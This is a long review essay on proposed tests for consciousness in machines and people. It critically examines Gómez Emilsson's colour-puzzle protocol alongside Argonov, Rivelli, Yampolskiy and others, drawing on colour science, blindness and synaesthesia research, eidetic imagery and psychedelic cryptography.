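Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is conscious, and that a conscious model would raise the puzzle in 20% of trials and a non-conscious one in 2%. Because 20% is ten times 2%, if the model raises the puzzle in a trial, the odds that it is conscious increase tenfold, from 1:9 to 10:9, and the probability rises from 10% to about 53%. If it does not raise the puzzle, the probability falls only to about 8%.

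Suppose some discussion of consciousness remained in the training text, so that a non-conscious model would raise the puzzle 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio then falls to 2, and a pass increases the probability that the model is conscious from 10% to only about 18%. The test's value therefore depends heavily on how often a non-conscious model would produce the same words.

As an example, Rivelli suggests running 1,000 conversations of a million words each. Repetition would help show that the model had not produced the puzzle by chance. But if the model had learned the puzzle from a novel that the researchers forgot to remove from its training data, it might repeat the puzzle in hundreds of conversations. Because these conversations would all draw on the same novel, multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

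Rivelli proposes a control group of models trained on an even more limited collection of text that certainly contains nothing about consciousness. If these models raised the puzzles as often as the others, the text withheld from them could not explain the result. But although the researchers would know that the control models had not read about consciousness, they would not know that the models lacked it, so they could not use the control group to measure how often non-conscious systems pass.

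### Removing human talk about experience

Rivelli tried questions of this kind on several language models. Their answers drew on published theories, as he expected, because their training text included much of the philosophy and psychology of consciousness. Li and Zhang exclude such models from their test for the same reason. A language model's claim to have wondered what red looks like to other people may only repeat what people have written.

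Deleting philosophy books from the training text would still leave many references to experience. Novels describe what it is like to be lonely, patients write about pain, and a recipe may warn that a sauce will look darker than expected. Rivelli thinks that any text rich enough to teach a model to converse would probably contain such references. A filter would have to detect extremely indirect connections with experience, and he suspects that this may be impossible in principle because areas of knowledge depend so much on one another. Cutting more text could leave the model unable to reason or converse well, and its failure to raise puzzles about experience would then be weak evidence that it lacks consciousness.

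In 2025 Rivelli knew of no ready-made system of the kind he needed. He thought the software was feasible but doubted that anyone could prepare the text, so he recommended treating his proposal as a thought experiment.

Knowledge of consciousness can enter a machine through its design as well as through text. Argonov warns that builders might put such knowledge into a machine without noticing, and that a machine designed to pass his test would contain it implicitly. Selection could have the same effect. If a company built a thousand models and kept the one that spoke most movingly about its inner life, human ideas about consciousness would have shaped the result, even if that model had never been trained on any text about them.

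The puzzle test shares part of this difficulty. Gómez Emilsson keeps the puzzle secret, controls what the candidate sees and cuts it off from the internet around the time of the trial, but these precautions don't remove what the candidate learned earlier. A language model will have read a great deal about colour. His protocol also connects the candidate to a human brain that holds many colour memories, whereas Argonov's computer would at least start without such memories.

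A phenomenal puzzle requires a measurement that the tester can check. In conversation-based tests, someone has to judge whether a remark about death or dreams shows real understanding, and the results of the imitation game suggest that people judge this poorly. A wrong number is easier to recognise than a shallow remark, but a correct number could still have come from a process without experience.

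### Tests that use shared illusions

A test can also keep the answer from the candidate by using a new question. Yampolskiy (2017), in *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, proposes showing the candidate a new visual illusion and asking what it sees. A multiple-choice question might be how many black dots appear in a pattern, or how many of its lines are curved. The correct answer is the one people give when they experience the illusion, even if measuring the pattern would give a different one. Yampolskiy argues that a candidate that has never encountered the illusion can find this answer only by experiencing it.

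As with the colour puzzle, the answer in Yampolskiy's test depends on the perceiver as well as the light that reaches it. But his test is much easier to run because it needs no bridge or private vocabulary. He accepts that a candidate might fail and still have qualia, especially if they differ from human qualia.

Repeating the test with new illusions guards against lucky guesses, but it does not rule out a process that reliably gives the human answer without any experience.

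Such processes may already exist. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that point the opposite way. Yampolskiy cites artificial neural networks that make the same mistake and concludes that even today's simple AI systems are "rudimentary conscious".

But a review he quotes describes other ways to produce such mistakes. Some artificial models copy the filtering done by cells in the visual system, and others use statistics about the environment. For example, a filter that blurs the picture could shift the apparent end of each line towards its fins. The line with outward fins would then measure longer than the one with arrowheads. The filter and the picture would be enough to explain the system's answer without assuming that it has experiences, though it might still have them.

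If a network shares a human illusion, it probably processes pictures in a way that resembles human vision. In the same way, if two thermometers from the same factory both read two degrees too high, the shared error is good evidence that they work alike, though it is no evidence that either feels warmth. How much a shared illusion supports consciousness in the network depends on whether one thinks that kind of processing produces experience, so a functionalist will give it more weight than someone who thinks biology is essential.

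Yampolskiy considers the objection that a system might use a model of human psychology to predict what people would see. He replies that if the model generates experiences, the whole system has them. But this does not cover the case the objection raises, in which a system predicts the answer without generating any experience, as a psychologist who has lost their sight might do after reading enough research on illusions.

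### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that even if the developers kept the machine perfectly isolated from outside information, the people who wanted Schneider and Turner's test would have no good reason to trust the result.

Someone who wants a test for machine consciousness worries that a machine's inner structure might let it act as though conscious without having any experience. They may doubt that silicon can support consciousness, or that a program made of if-then rules can. If the machine passes, one explanation is that it is conscious. There will also be a mechanical explanation, a step-by-step account of how its hardware and software produced each answer.

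The two explanations need not conflict. A complete account of a person's brain might explain everything the person says about their feelings, and the processes it describes would presumably be involved in having those feelings. But the sceptic doubts that the machine's processes are involved in having feelings. The machine answered the test questions using the same kind of processes that made the sceptic suspicious, so a pass gives the sceptic little reason to change their mind. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this the audience problem, since people who were never suspicious did not need the test.

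Udell and Schwitzgebel make the same objection to Schneider's second proposal, the Chip Test, which would actually replace a person's brain with silicon chips, step by step. After each step, the person would check whether any experience had disappeared. Schneider wants a test because she does not trust what the person would say once the whole brain was silicon. Udell and Schwitzgebel ask why anyone with that doubt should trust reports made when the brain is already nine-tenths silicon. Gradual replacement does not help, because people can easily overlook slow changes.

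Gómez Emilsson's protocol avoids this difficulty. Nobody replaces any part of the tester's brain, and the tester checks the answer after the bridge is removed. If the tester's judgements about their own colour experience were reliable before the trial, they should still be reliable then. However, those judgements concern the tester's experience, not the candidate's.

The audience problem affects the main argument of the puzzle test. Someone may doubt that a silicon candidate is conscious because its hardware might produce intelligent behaviour without experience. Counting colour steps is also intelligent behaviour. When the candidate returns the correct number, there will be a mechanical explanation of how it did so, and the doubter can suspect that this explanation is complete without experience.

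Gómez Emilsson can reply that the puzzle is different because solving it requires phenomenal binding. Udell and Schwitzgebel allow for such a reply, since they accept that a test might satisfy someone with just the right kind of doubt. Gómez Emilsson is convinced that only a bound experience can compare colours, but he does not know whether a particular candidate has bound experiences. Anyone in this position has reason to run the test and to believe the result.

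How many other people would find the test useful depends on how well he can defend the claim about binding. A functionalist would accept a less demanding test, and someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells would reject a machine even if it passed. Both would need to be convinced about binding before they had any use for a bridge.

The problem is less serious when the candidate is another human, because someone can doubt that a patient is conscious without doubting that a human brain can be conscious. But for such a patient, the bridge would add little to simpler tests such as command following.

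### The tests side by side

| Test | Task | What the testers withhold | What a pass is meant to show | How a non-conscious system might pass | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Convince an interrogator that one is the human | The witnesses' identities | The machine can think (Turing), or is conscious (later writers) | By imitating human conversation | Interrogators can tell the machine from a person |
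| Argonov's test | Raise all the main puzzles about consciousness | All philosophical knowledge and discussion, and models of other creatures | The machine is conscious and materialism is true | By making a systematic error about itself, or through knowledge its builders included unknowingly | Nothing, according to Argonov |
| Schneider and Turner's AI Consciousness Test | Talk naturally about such ideas as surviving death and swapping bodies | Internet access and most information about consciousness | The machine knows experience from its own case | By combining the ordinary concepts it needs to understand the questions | The machine may lack experience, or may not have understood |
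| Li and Zhang's criterion | Describe the main features of consciousness | All outside information about consciousness | The machine is conscious, as surely as other people are | By forming another concept with the same features | Nothing definite, since the criterion is only sufficient |
| Rivelli's test | Raise puzzles about qualia in long conversations | All text that discusses consciousness, even indirectly | The machine is more probably conscious than before | By using traces of human ideas left in its training text | Consciousness becomes slightly less probable with each silent conversation |
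| Yampolskiy's test | Report what a new illusion looks like | The illusion and the human answer to it | The candidate has at least some experiences | By processing pictures with filters or statistics that cause the same errors | The candidate may have no qualia, or qualia unlike a human's |
| Gómez Emilsson's puzzle test | Map colours by how different they look | The puzzle until just before the first merger, and the internet during the trial | The candidate was conscious while it worked alone | By measuring colours with human-like sensitivity, or using what it already knows about them | The candidate may be conscious but unable to solve the puzzle |

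## Whether a colour puzzle can be solved without colour experience

Gómez Emilsson's argument depends on the premise that anything that solves the puzzle does so by comparing and manipulating its own qualia. Colour scientists have spent decades measuring how different colours look to people, and their results provide a fairly direct test of this premise for his example.

### Calculating the answer

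CIELAB, the colour space that Gómez Emilsson's answer sheet is based on, gives every colour three numbers. The first is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The second runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the third from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

Take a light brown at (60, 20, 30) and an olive at (60, −4, 37). They are equally light, and they differ by 24 units between green and red and by 7 units between blue and yellow. The distance formula of 1976 treats these as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

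√(0² + 24² + 7²) = √625 = 25.

The documentation of Colour, a software library for colour science, gives 2.3 of these units as one just noticeable difference. The brown and the olive are 25 units apart, or about 11 just noticeable differences.

A program can apply the formula in a few lines, and a person with a calculator can apply it without seeing the colours. Qualia Computing's 2016 protocol allows the candidate an offline computer, which is enough to run the formula. Even if the experimenters supplied a computer that only displays colours, a machine candidate might have the formula in its own memory and could get the coordinates of the two patches from a light sensor.

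The memory thread might reveal the trick, since it would contain a calculation instead of a series of looks, but the merged subject could not be sure the record was reliable.

### Where the formula came from

Gómez Emilsson could reply that the formula works only because people with colour experience supplied the data. This is historically correct. Brainard (2022) explains in *Proximity matters* that CIELAB starts from experiments in which people matched a light by mixing three others. Their matches show which lights look the same, but not how different two non-matching lights look. The designers of CIELAB therefore reshaped the space so that the distance between two similar colours would predict how easily people could tell them apart.

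In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) trace this reshaping to two sets of human judgements. The first came from David MacAdam, who measured how much people's matches varied when they adjusted a mixture of lights. The variation around each colour formed an ellipse, and later researchers looked for a space in which the ellipses would become circles. The second came from the Munsell system, a set of colour samples that researchers had tried to space evenly by appearance. The designers of CIEDE2000, a revised formula from 2000, added corrections for lightness, hue and strength of colour, which they fitted to further judgements.

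The formula is therefore a compressed record of what people could see. A tide table likewise exists because somebody measured the sea, but a person can read it without ever having seen the sea. The formula's history supports the claim that somebody once compared colours, but Gómez Emilsson's argument requires the candidate itself to have compared them.

A program can also make one small judgement after another, which he might say is what solving the puzzle requires, rather than looking up a distance. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) showed eight people three coloured shapes at a time, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out. They defined the threshold as the difference at which a person chose correctly two-thirds of the time, against one-third for guessing. This definition depends only on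 how often the choice is right, so it applies to a camera as well as to a person.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a model to about 6,000 of each person's choices. The model gives each of the three shapes a position in colour space, adds random error, and picks the shape outside the closest pair as the odd one out. They tested it on another 6,000 choices by the same person, from which they measured 25 thresholds. The predicted and measured thresholds had an average correlation of 0.84, and for every participant their margins of error overlapped in at least 22 of the 25 cases.

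A candidate running such a model could change a cyan little by little, judge after each change whether it could tell the new patch from the old, and count the steps to orange. Gómez Emilsson thinks these judgements require qualia, but few people would think the model has any. However, the model covers only colours of equal lightness, and it learned its pattern of errors from people.

These results do not show that a machine without human data would arrive at the human counts. Hong and colleagues found that the simplest models of how signals from the eye turn into colour judgements predict the wrong pattern of thresholds, though models with several stages of processing may do better. If a machine with no human data and no model of human vision produced the human numbers, its success would be harder to explain without colour experience. But the protocol allows the candidate to know about human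 vision, and a candidate that has just been part of a merged subject could hardly be ignorant of it.

### What blind and colour-blind people know about colour

The answer to the original version of the puzzle is a map of colour and its axes, not a number. In a very similar task, psychologists have asked people to rank pairs of colours by similarity. A statistical procedure called multidimensional scaling then places the colours so that the distances between them fit the ranking as well as possible.

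Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper gave this task to 14 sighted adults and six adults blind from birth, using the names of nine colours. The sighted group's rankings produced a circle running from red through orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue and purple to violet. The blind group's produced little more than a cluster of warm colours and a cluster of cool ones.

Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, repeated the experiment with three groups of 16 students and got a different result. Even the group blind from birth produced the circle, except that it swapped gold with yellow and purple with violet. But its members agreed with one another much less.

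| Group | Variation in the rankings that a flat map explained | People for whom the group's map explained more than half of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 79% | 16 of 16 |
| Blind since about the age of 15 | 72% | 15 of 16 |
| Blind from birth | 44% | 7 of 16 |

Five of the students who were born blind said they had thought of a rainbow, a colour wheel or something similar, and ten said they had not. The five students' maps were no better than those of the other ten. When Marmor asked the students how they had learned about colours, they mentioned chance conversations about things such as rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress.

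Shepard and Cooper's *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), the final report of the earlier research, is less favourable to the blind participants. Their results all fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision, although some overlapped with those of colour-blind people.

Colour-blind participants produced the normal colour circle when they ranked the names of colours, but when they ranked the colours themselves, red and green ended up close together. They knew that red and green belonged far apart, even though the two looked alike to them. One participant was a rod monochromat, who had no working colour receptors and saw only lighter and darker shades, yet came close to the normal arrangement from the names alone.

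Other experiments also indicate that people can learn a good deal about colour from language. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that they found the blind participants had a rich understanding of colour that went beyond facts such as that bananas are yellow.

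Blind people's knowledge of colour is patchier where it depends on associations. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match musical tones to named colours. Blind participants made much the same matches as sighted ones but did not distinguish red from green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

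People can give similar answers using different parts of the brain. The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza and his colleagues scanned people while they answered questions about colours and rainbows. Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that in people born blind, the responses to "red" were in the same areas as the responses to "justice". Young (2019), in *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?*, reports that in sighted people the two words involved different regions. A tester who saw only the answers would not know which regions a person had used.

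These experiments show that a person can get the broad layout of the colour map right without ever having experienced colour. They do not supply a false positive for Gómez Emilsson's test, because blind people are conscious, and one who passed would be correctly judged so.

Gómez Emilsson could widen his premise to say that a blind solver still relies on some kind of experience, such as that of thinking about what people say. That may be true, but he would lose the special connection between colour qualia and the solution. If any conscious thought is enough, ordinary conversation could also count as a test, and he rejects it as one.

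This evidence is less of a problem for the numerical version of the puzzle. Nobody in these experiments had to say how many steps separate a particular cyan from a particular orange, and a word like "turquoise" covers many shades. Conversation seems to teach people roughly where colours belong, but it is unlikely to teach them the number of steps between two shades. A candidate without colour vision would need the formula to work that out.

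### Colour in language models

Language models trained only on text recover some of the same layout. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues studied BERT and other early models, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They compared the arrangement of the colour terms in these models with the positions of the matching colour samples in CIELAB. The two arrangements partly matched. The match was closer for larger models than for smaller ones, and markedly closer for BERT than for simple statistics about which words occur together.

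In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were, and compared the ratings with human ones. They regard the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information text contains, since a better model might extract more. For colours, they gave the models wavelengths or hex codes, which are strings of digits specifying the amounts of red, green and blue. The task is therefore easier than it sounds, because similar colours often have similar codes.

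A year later, *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) described GPT-4 as particularly successful at capturing human similarity judgements about colour, sound and touch. All of these models are now old. A newer one that can write and run a program can calculate the distance between two colours instead of estimating it.

A pocket calculator is a better counterexample to Gómez Emilsson's premise than a language model, because people disagree about whether language models have experiences. Language models do show that ordinary text contains part of the colour map, so removing the books on colour science would not keep that part from a candidate.

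### Mental rotation and blindsight

Like colour puzzles, some other tasks seem to require experience until someone does them without it. In tests of mental rotation, people look at drawings of two objects and decide whether one is a rotated copy of the other. Many say they do this by rotating an image in their mind.

The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues studied a patient, MX, who abruptly lost the ability to form mental images. He reported almost no imagery, yet he scored normally on standard tests that psychologists had thought depended on it. His brain activity and his results on tasks such as mental rotation suggested that he was using a different strategy. MX was awake and could see the drawings used in the rotation task, so he was not a zombie. But it would have been wrong to take his correct answers as proof that he was rotating a mental image.

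Blindsight comes closer to what the colour puzzle requires, because it involves telling things apart. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their field of view. When pressed to guess, they can still point to a light there or say which way something moved, far more often than by chance. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who did much of the early research, took this to be visual discrimination without awareness.

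Others, including the philosopher Ian Phillips, think the patients discriminate using faint, degraded experiences that they are reluctant to describe as seeing. Someone with a vague impression may say no when asked "Did you see anything?", and then use that impression when they have to choose between two answers.

If Weiskrantz is right, a human brain can compare stimuli without experiencing them, which counts against the premise, but if Phillips is right, blindsight has no bearing on it. Even on Weiskrantz's reading, the patients' ability is crude, and they usually have to be coaxed into using it. Someone who relied on blindsight would be unlikely to start a long series of fine colour comparisons, let alone complete it.

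### Whether the puzzle has one exact answer

A marker can only grade answers to a colour puzzle if the puzzle has a correct solution. Measuring felt differences in just noticeable differences may not establish one, because recent experiments suggest that a large felt difference between two colours is not the sum of the small differences between them.

In 2022 Roxana Bujack and her colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory published an experiment on shades of grey. Participants saw three shades and judged which of two was more different from the third. The experiment used 320 sets of three shades around five central ones, with 250 to 300 responses to each set (Teti and colleagues, 2022, *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*). The responses fitted best when the researchers allowed large differences to count for less than the sum of the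 small differences within them. The laboratory quotes Bujack as saying that the exact geometry of the resulting colour space is not yet known.

The researchers call this effect diminishing returns. In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025) tested 755 participants for it with two series of colours, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. They found it in both, but to different degrees. A correction they worked out for one series gave poorer predictions for the other, so no single conversion turns step counts into felt differences for every colour.

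This means two solvers can follow the puzzle's instructions and draw different maps. Suppose colour B lies between A and C, ten steps from each, but the difference between A and C feels as large as 17 steps rather than 20. A solver who counts steps will draw the three colours in a straight line, while one who goes by felt difference will draw a bend at B, with an angle of about 116 degrees.

Brainard mentions two reservations about the 2022 experiment. The researchers assumed, plausibly but without establishing it, that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys. They also pooled the answers of many people, so small differences may still add up for each person separately. Stark and colleagues report that an in-person experiment gave results consistent with the online one, but that does not settle the question about pooling.

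*Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) reports that people's sensitivity to barely visible colour differences and their sensitivity to larger ones follow roughly opposite trends across half of the hue circle. *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* (2019) reports that the structure of this space depends on how observers think about colour. When observers judged similarity without guidance, their judgements tended to group colours into categories with no natural order.

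Frerichs avoids much of this by asking for a number of steps, but the number depends on the route. Someone can go from cyan to orange through grey, or round the hue circle through green and yellow. Hong and colleagues found that people are most sensitive near grey, so the part of the first route near grey contains more steps than its length suggests. The obvious rule is to take the route with the fewest steps, but the candidate would have to know the thresholds over a whole region of colours to find it.

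Hong and colleagues note that thresholds also vary with the task, the stimuli and what the eyes have adapted to. Practice matters too, at least according to the notes in the Colour documentation, which state that only experienced observers notice a difference of between one and two units. Such an observer would count at least 12 steps from the brown to the olive, and perhaps as many as 25.

Careful counting is also slow. Hong and colleagues used 240 trials to measure each threshold they used to check their model, and a session of 1,000 trials took about an hour and a half. At that rate, measuring 23 steps would take more than eight hours, with the tester sedated throughout. A quicker method would give a less exact number.

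The marker would therefore have to accept a range of answers. If the correct number is 11 and the marker accepts anything from 8 to 14, a random guess between 1 and 50 has a 14% chance of being accepted. The chance of guessing five answers in a row is then about 1 in 19,000 rather than 1 in 300 million, so luck remains a minor worry.

Calculation is a greater problem, because a tolerant marker would also accept answers from a rough formula. For the brown and the olive, the 1976 formula gives a distance of 25, and CIEDE2000 gives about 19. Hong and colleagues took 2.5 units as roughly one threshold when comparing their results with the formulas. At that rate, the distances come to 10 and about 8 steps, and both answers would pass. Strict marking might catch a candidate using the 1976 formula, whose predictions Hong and colleagues found to bear "little resemblance" to their measurements. But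 CIEDE2000 came much closer, and strict marking would also fail honest candidates whose eyes differ a little from the tester's.

Asking for the axes of colour space instead of a number does not make colour experience necessary. Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, define hue, saturation and lightness entirely in terms of how similar colours look to people, so a program could in principle work out the axes from a sufficiently full table of similarity judgements.

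### Puzzles about the tester's own experience

Formulas, books and language models all contain what people have in common, so the best way to fix the test is to ask about something specific to the tester that nobody, including the tester, has written down.

Suppose that during the first merger the tester remembers the taste of seven dishes their family used to cook. After the separation, the candidate has to rank six of them by how similar they taste to the seventh. The tester has never made this comparison, but can check the ranking afterwards by remembering the dishes or cooking them. There are 720 possible rankings, so the candidate is unlikely to guess correctly, and adding a second set of dishes would make a lucky guess even less likely.

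This would prevent the puzzle from being solved by calculation in CIELAB. It would also prevent a language model from solving it using its training, provided that the tester chose dishes whose similarity other people could not predict. Two soups made from the same stock would be a poor choice, since anyone could guess that they taste alike.

Colour is rather poorly suited to this kind of puzzle. Koenderink and colleagues asked eight people to adjust a colour until it looked clearly different in quality from another, and repeated this around 35 colours. The pattern was very similar for everyone apart from its overall scale, with some people wanting a bigger change than others around every colour. A candidate could therefore get close to a particular tester's answers by multiplying the average map by one number. Hong and colleagues found individual differences, mostly far from grey, but also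 the same broad regularities in all eight participants. Tastes, smells or the colours that some people with synaesthesia see when they read letters would probably vary more between people.

The repair has a drawback, because it reverses one of the precautions the protocol needs. In the original puzzle, the candidate would be contaminated if it kept any of the tester's colour memories after the merger. In the repaired version, it must keep the tester's memories of the seven dishes, or it will have nothing to compare. The experimenters would want the bridge to pass on enough for the candidate to make the comparison, but nothing that already contains the result.

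The repair also does not exclude a candidate that computes the answer from what it received. Someone can compare two recordings of a song by measuring the sound waves, without listening to either. Similarly, a system with a copy of the tester's brain activity for each dish might measure how alike the patterns are and rank them accordingly, even though the tester never made the comparison. Hong and colleagues' model predicted choices it had not learned from, using only about 6,000 answers from each person, and a record of brain activity could contain far more information.

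The tester could instead ask about the candidate's own peculiarities, such as its personal scale for colour differences, which is not in any book. The candidate would then need nothing from the tester to answer. But a camera also has its own sensitivities, which a program could measure. The tester also could not check the answer after the separation, because it would concern the candidate's experience rather than the tester's. Only the merged subject could check it, and by then the candidate's brain might be acting as an exocortex.

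Gómez Emilsson has a reasonable practical defence. To rank the dishes from brain activity, a system would have to know which similarities between patterns correspond to similarities in taste, and nobody yet knows this in nearly enough detail. If a candidate passed today, it would be very hard to explain its success as calculation from brain activity. But the test cannot be run until there is a phenomenal bridge and a qualia calibrator, and engineers who could match the experiences of two brains would probably know a great deal about which patterns go with which tastes.

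## Tasks that detect a private experience in people

Psychologists and artists have built simpler tests of private experience that don't require connecting two brains. Each is a task that should be much easier for people who have a particular experience, such as seeing colours in black print. Researchers can also give the task to people who lack that experience to see how often they succeed without it.

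### Finding shapes by synaesthetic colour

People with grapheme-colour synaesthesia experience colours when they see letters or digits, even in black print. One person might see every 2 as red and every 5 as green. As many as 1% to 2% of adults have this form of synaesthesia. Their reports alone don't establish whether they experience the colours or only remember associations, perhaps from coloured fridge magnets they played with as children.

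Ramachandran and Hubbard (2001), in *Psychophysical investigations into the neural basis of synaesthesia*, looked for a task in which synaesthetic colours would help. They showed people black characters on a white background for one second. Some of the characters formed a square, rectangle, triangle or diamond, and participants had to say which. In the best-known version, 2s form a triangle among scattered 5s. The digits are drawn with straight lines, which makes them mirror images and hard to tell apart at a glance. Someone who sees the 2s as red and the 5s as green should notice a red triangle.

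The main experiment used other characters, such as a triangle of Hs among Ps and Fs. The researchers chose the characters so that the shape and its background would have contrasting colours for each synaesthete. Two synaesthetes identified 81% of the shapes, compared with 59% for 40 people without synaesthesia and 25% expected from guessing.

Ramachandran and Hubbard (2003) asked how synaesthetes could be "performing the task better than non-synaesthetes" if the colours they reported were not genuine. Anyone can claim to see colours, but it is hard to fake being better at a visual task. In another paper, *Synaesthesia*, they wrote that these and other experiments "prove conclusively" that synaesthesia is a genuine perceptual phenomenon.

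Two people are too few to support such a general conclusion, and later experiments gave mixed results. Hubbard and colleagues (2005) repeated the shape task with six synaesthetes. Edquist and colleagues (2006) instead asked people to find a target among similar characters. *Synaesthetic colours do not camouflage form in visual search* (Gheri, Chopping and Morgan, 2008) also used a search task. *Do Synesthetes Have a General Advantage in Visual Search and Episodic Memory?* (Rothen and Meier, 2009) and *Grapheme-colour synaesthesia improves detection of embedded shapes* (Ward, Jonas and colleagues, 2009) used shapes again.

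| Experiment | Synaesthetes | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Hubbard, 2001 | 2 | 40 | 81% correct against 59% |
| Hubbard and colleagues, 2005 | 6 | Separate controls for each synaesthete | Five of the six did better than their controls |
| Edquist and colleagues, 2006 | 14 | 14 | No advantage |
| Gheri and colleagues, 2008 | 7 | 7 | No difference |
| Rothen and Meier, 2009 | 13 | 13 | No significant difference |
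| Ward and colleagues, 2009 | 36 | 36 | 41% correct against 32% |

Gheri and colleagues included a condition in which synaesthetic colours should have made the search harder. This was useful because a synaesthete who was trying harder than the controls would do better in both conditions, while one who was using the colours would do better when they should help and worse when they should hinder. The researchers found neither effect.

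The experiments that found no advantage were small. If synaesthetes have an advantage as large as Ward and colleagues found, an experiment with 13 people in each group would miss it more often than not. Small experiments can also make an effect look larger than it is. Rothen and Meier noticed that three of their synaesthetes did clearly better than their matched controls. If they had tested only those three, they would have concluded that synaesthesia helps.

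Even when synaesthetic colours help, they help less than real ones. In the 2005 experiment, people without synaesthesia who saw the shapes in real colours did better than the synaesthetes. A later review, *The role of conceptual knowledge in understanding synaesthesia*, concludes that objective measurements generally show a difference between synaesthetic and real colour.

After each display, Ward and colleagues also asked the synaesthetes how much colour they had seen, which gave a more surprising result than the average scores.

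| Colour seen during the task | Synaesthetes | Shapes identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 41% |
| On fewer than half of the digits | 14 | 34% |
| On at least half of the digits | 5 | 62% |

The 17 who reported no colour during the task still scored higher than the controls' average of 32%. Ward and colleagues suggest that synaesthetic colours might guide people who are not aware of them. The 17 might also have had better eyesight or paid closer attention for reasons unrelated to synaesthesia. Either way, a good score did not show that someone had experienced colours during the task.

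The five who saw the most colour did much better, which fits the original idea. But all five told the researchers that the colours appeared bit by bit as they attended to the digits. Someone who took in more digits in one second would therefore see more colours and also have a better chance of finding the shape. The colours may have helped, but the scores alone do not show how much.

The task is also a poor way to identify individual synaesthetes. Ten of the 36 synaesthetes scored 50% or more, but so did at least one control. Synaesthesia is rare, so if one in 36 people without it scored that high, they would outnumber the high-scoring synaesthetes in the general population by at least about five to one. Rothen and Meier conclude that an advantage in visual search cannot be used to diagnose synaesthesia.

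The researchers had already identified the synaesthetes with a separate test of consistency. Participants chose a colour for each character from a palette of 144, then did so again two to three weeks later. The correlation between the two choices of hue was 0.94 for synaesthetes and 0.21 for controls. This test doesn't measure experience directly either, since a person with an excellent memory could also give consistent answers. But it is independent of the shape task, so the researchers could use it to check how well the shape task worked.

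### Fusing a pattern with a memory

Eidetic imagery is the reported ability to keep seeing a picture in detail after it is gone. According to Searleman's *Is there such a thing as a photographic memory?*, researchers usually identify it by putting an unfamiliar picture on an easel for 30 seconds, removing it, and asking the person what they can still see. People with the ability describe the missing picture in the present tense and seem to scan it for details. Most of them are children, and they often get details wrong or add things that were never there.

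Confident descriptions do not show whether someone is seeing an image or just remembering the picture well. In 1970 Charles Stromeyer and Joseph Psotka used a task that seemed to require an image. It used random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of nearly identical patterns of meaningless dots, with one region shifted slightly sideways in one of the patterns. When each eye sees one pattern at the same time, the brain combines them and the shifted region stands out in depth as a shape that neither pattern contains on its own.

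Their subject, whom they called Elizabeth, viewed the two patterns separately, one with each eye, and had to combine the one in front of her with a mental image of the one she had seen before. The Harvard Crimson's March 1970 article *Photographic Memories Do Exist* describes her as a 23-year-old teacher at Harvard and a skilled artist, and says the first patterns had 10,000 dots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Quasi-Perceptual Phenomena* says she could supposedly do the same with patterns of a million dots.

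The answer would be very hard to reach in any other way, because ordinary memory cannot hold the colours of 10,000 random dots, and someone who knew only one pattern could not infer the shape from it. The experiment was weak in its execution, because the researchers had one successful subject and nobody else has tested her. Today I Found Out's *Is Photographic Memory Actually a Thing?* reports that she refused further experiments, and that some critics thought she might have seen the combined image or overheard Stromeyer discussing it.

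In 1979 John Merritt looked for others like Elizabeth by publishing dot-pattern tests in newspapers across the United States. According to Today I Found Out, an estimated one million people took the test and 30 gave the correct answer. Merritt visited 15 of them, and none could do what she was said to have done.

The 30 correct answers show why supervision matters. A reader at home could have guessed, asked a friend, or found a way to look at both patterns together. If a small fraction of a million people did so, they would produce 30 correct answers even if nobody had an eidetic image. The visits did not prove Elizabeth's ability impossible, and 15 of the successful readers remained untested. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly advises against giving her case much weight.

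Children have done better on an easier version. The reference article *Eidetic Imagery* describes a task in which a child looks at one picture and then imagines it on top of a second. Together, the pictures form a third, meaningful one. Only the children already classed as eidetic could do this. However, ordinary pictures are much easier to remember than random dots, so a child with a good memory might work out how two of them fit together without seeing them combined. Researchers still disagree about whether eidetic imagery is a distinct phenomenon or just vivid visual memory.

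### Videos for people on psychedelic drugs

Gómez Emilsson has proposed a test of this kind himself. Qualia Computing's *How to secretly communicate with people on LSD* (2015) introduces psychedelic cryptography, messages that people should be able to read only while on a psychedelic drug. The simplest method uses tracers, the trails that bright or moving things leave in the visual field of someone on such a drug. A video shows small pieces of a letter one after another. A sober viewer sees each piece disappear before the next arrives, but someone with strong tracers sees the pieces last long enough to form the letter.

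Qualia Computing argues that a secret message only people on psychedelics could understand would show that their state of mind has an advantage in processing information. It also cites an earlier study by Harman and Fadiman, in which people became much better at finding hidden figures after taking LSD or mescaline, but acknowledges that the study had no drug-free control group.

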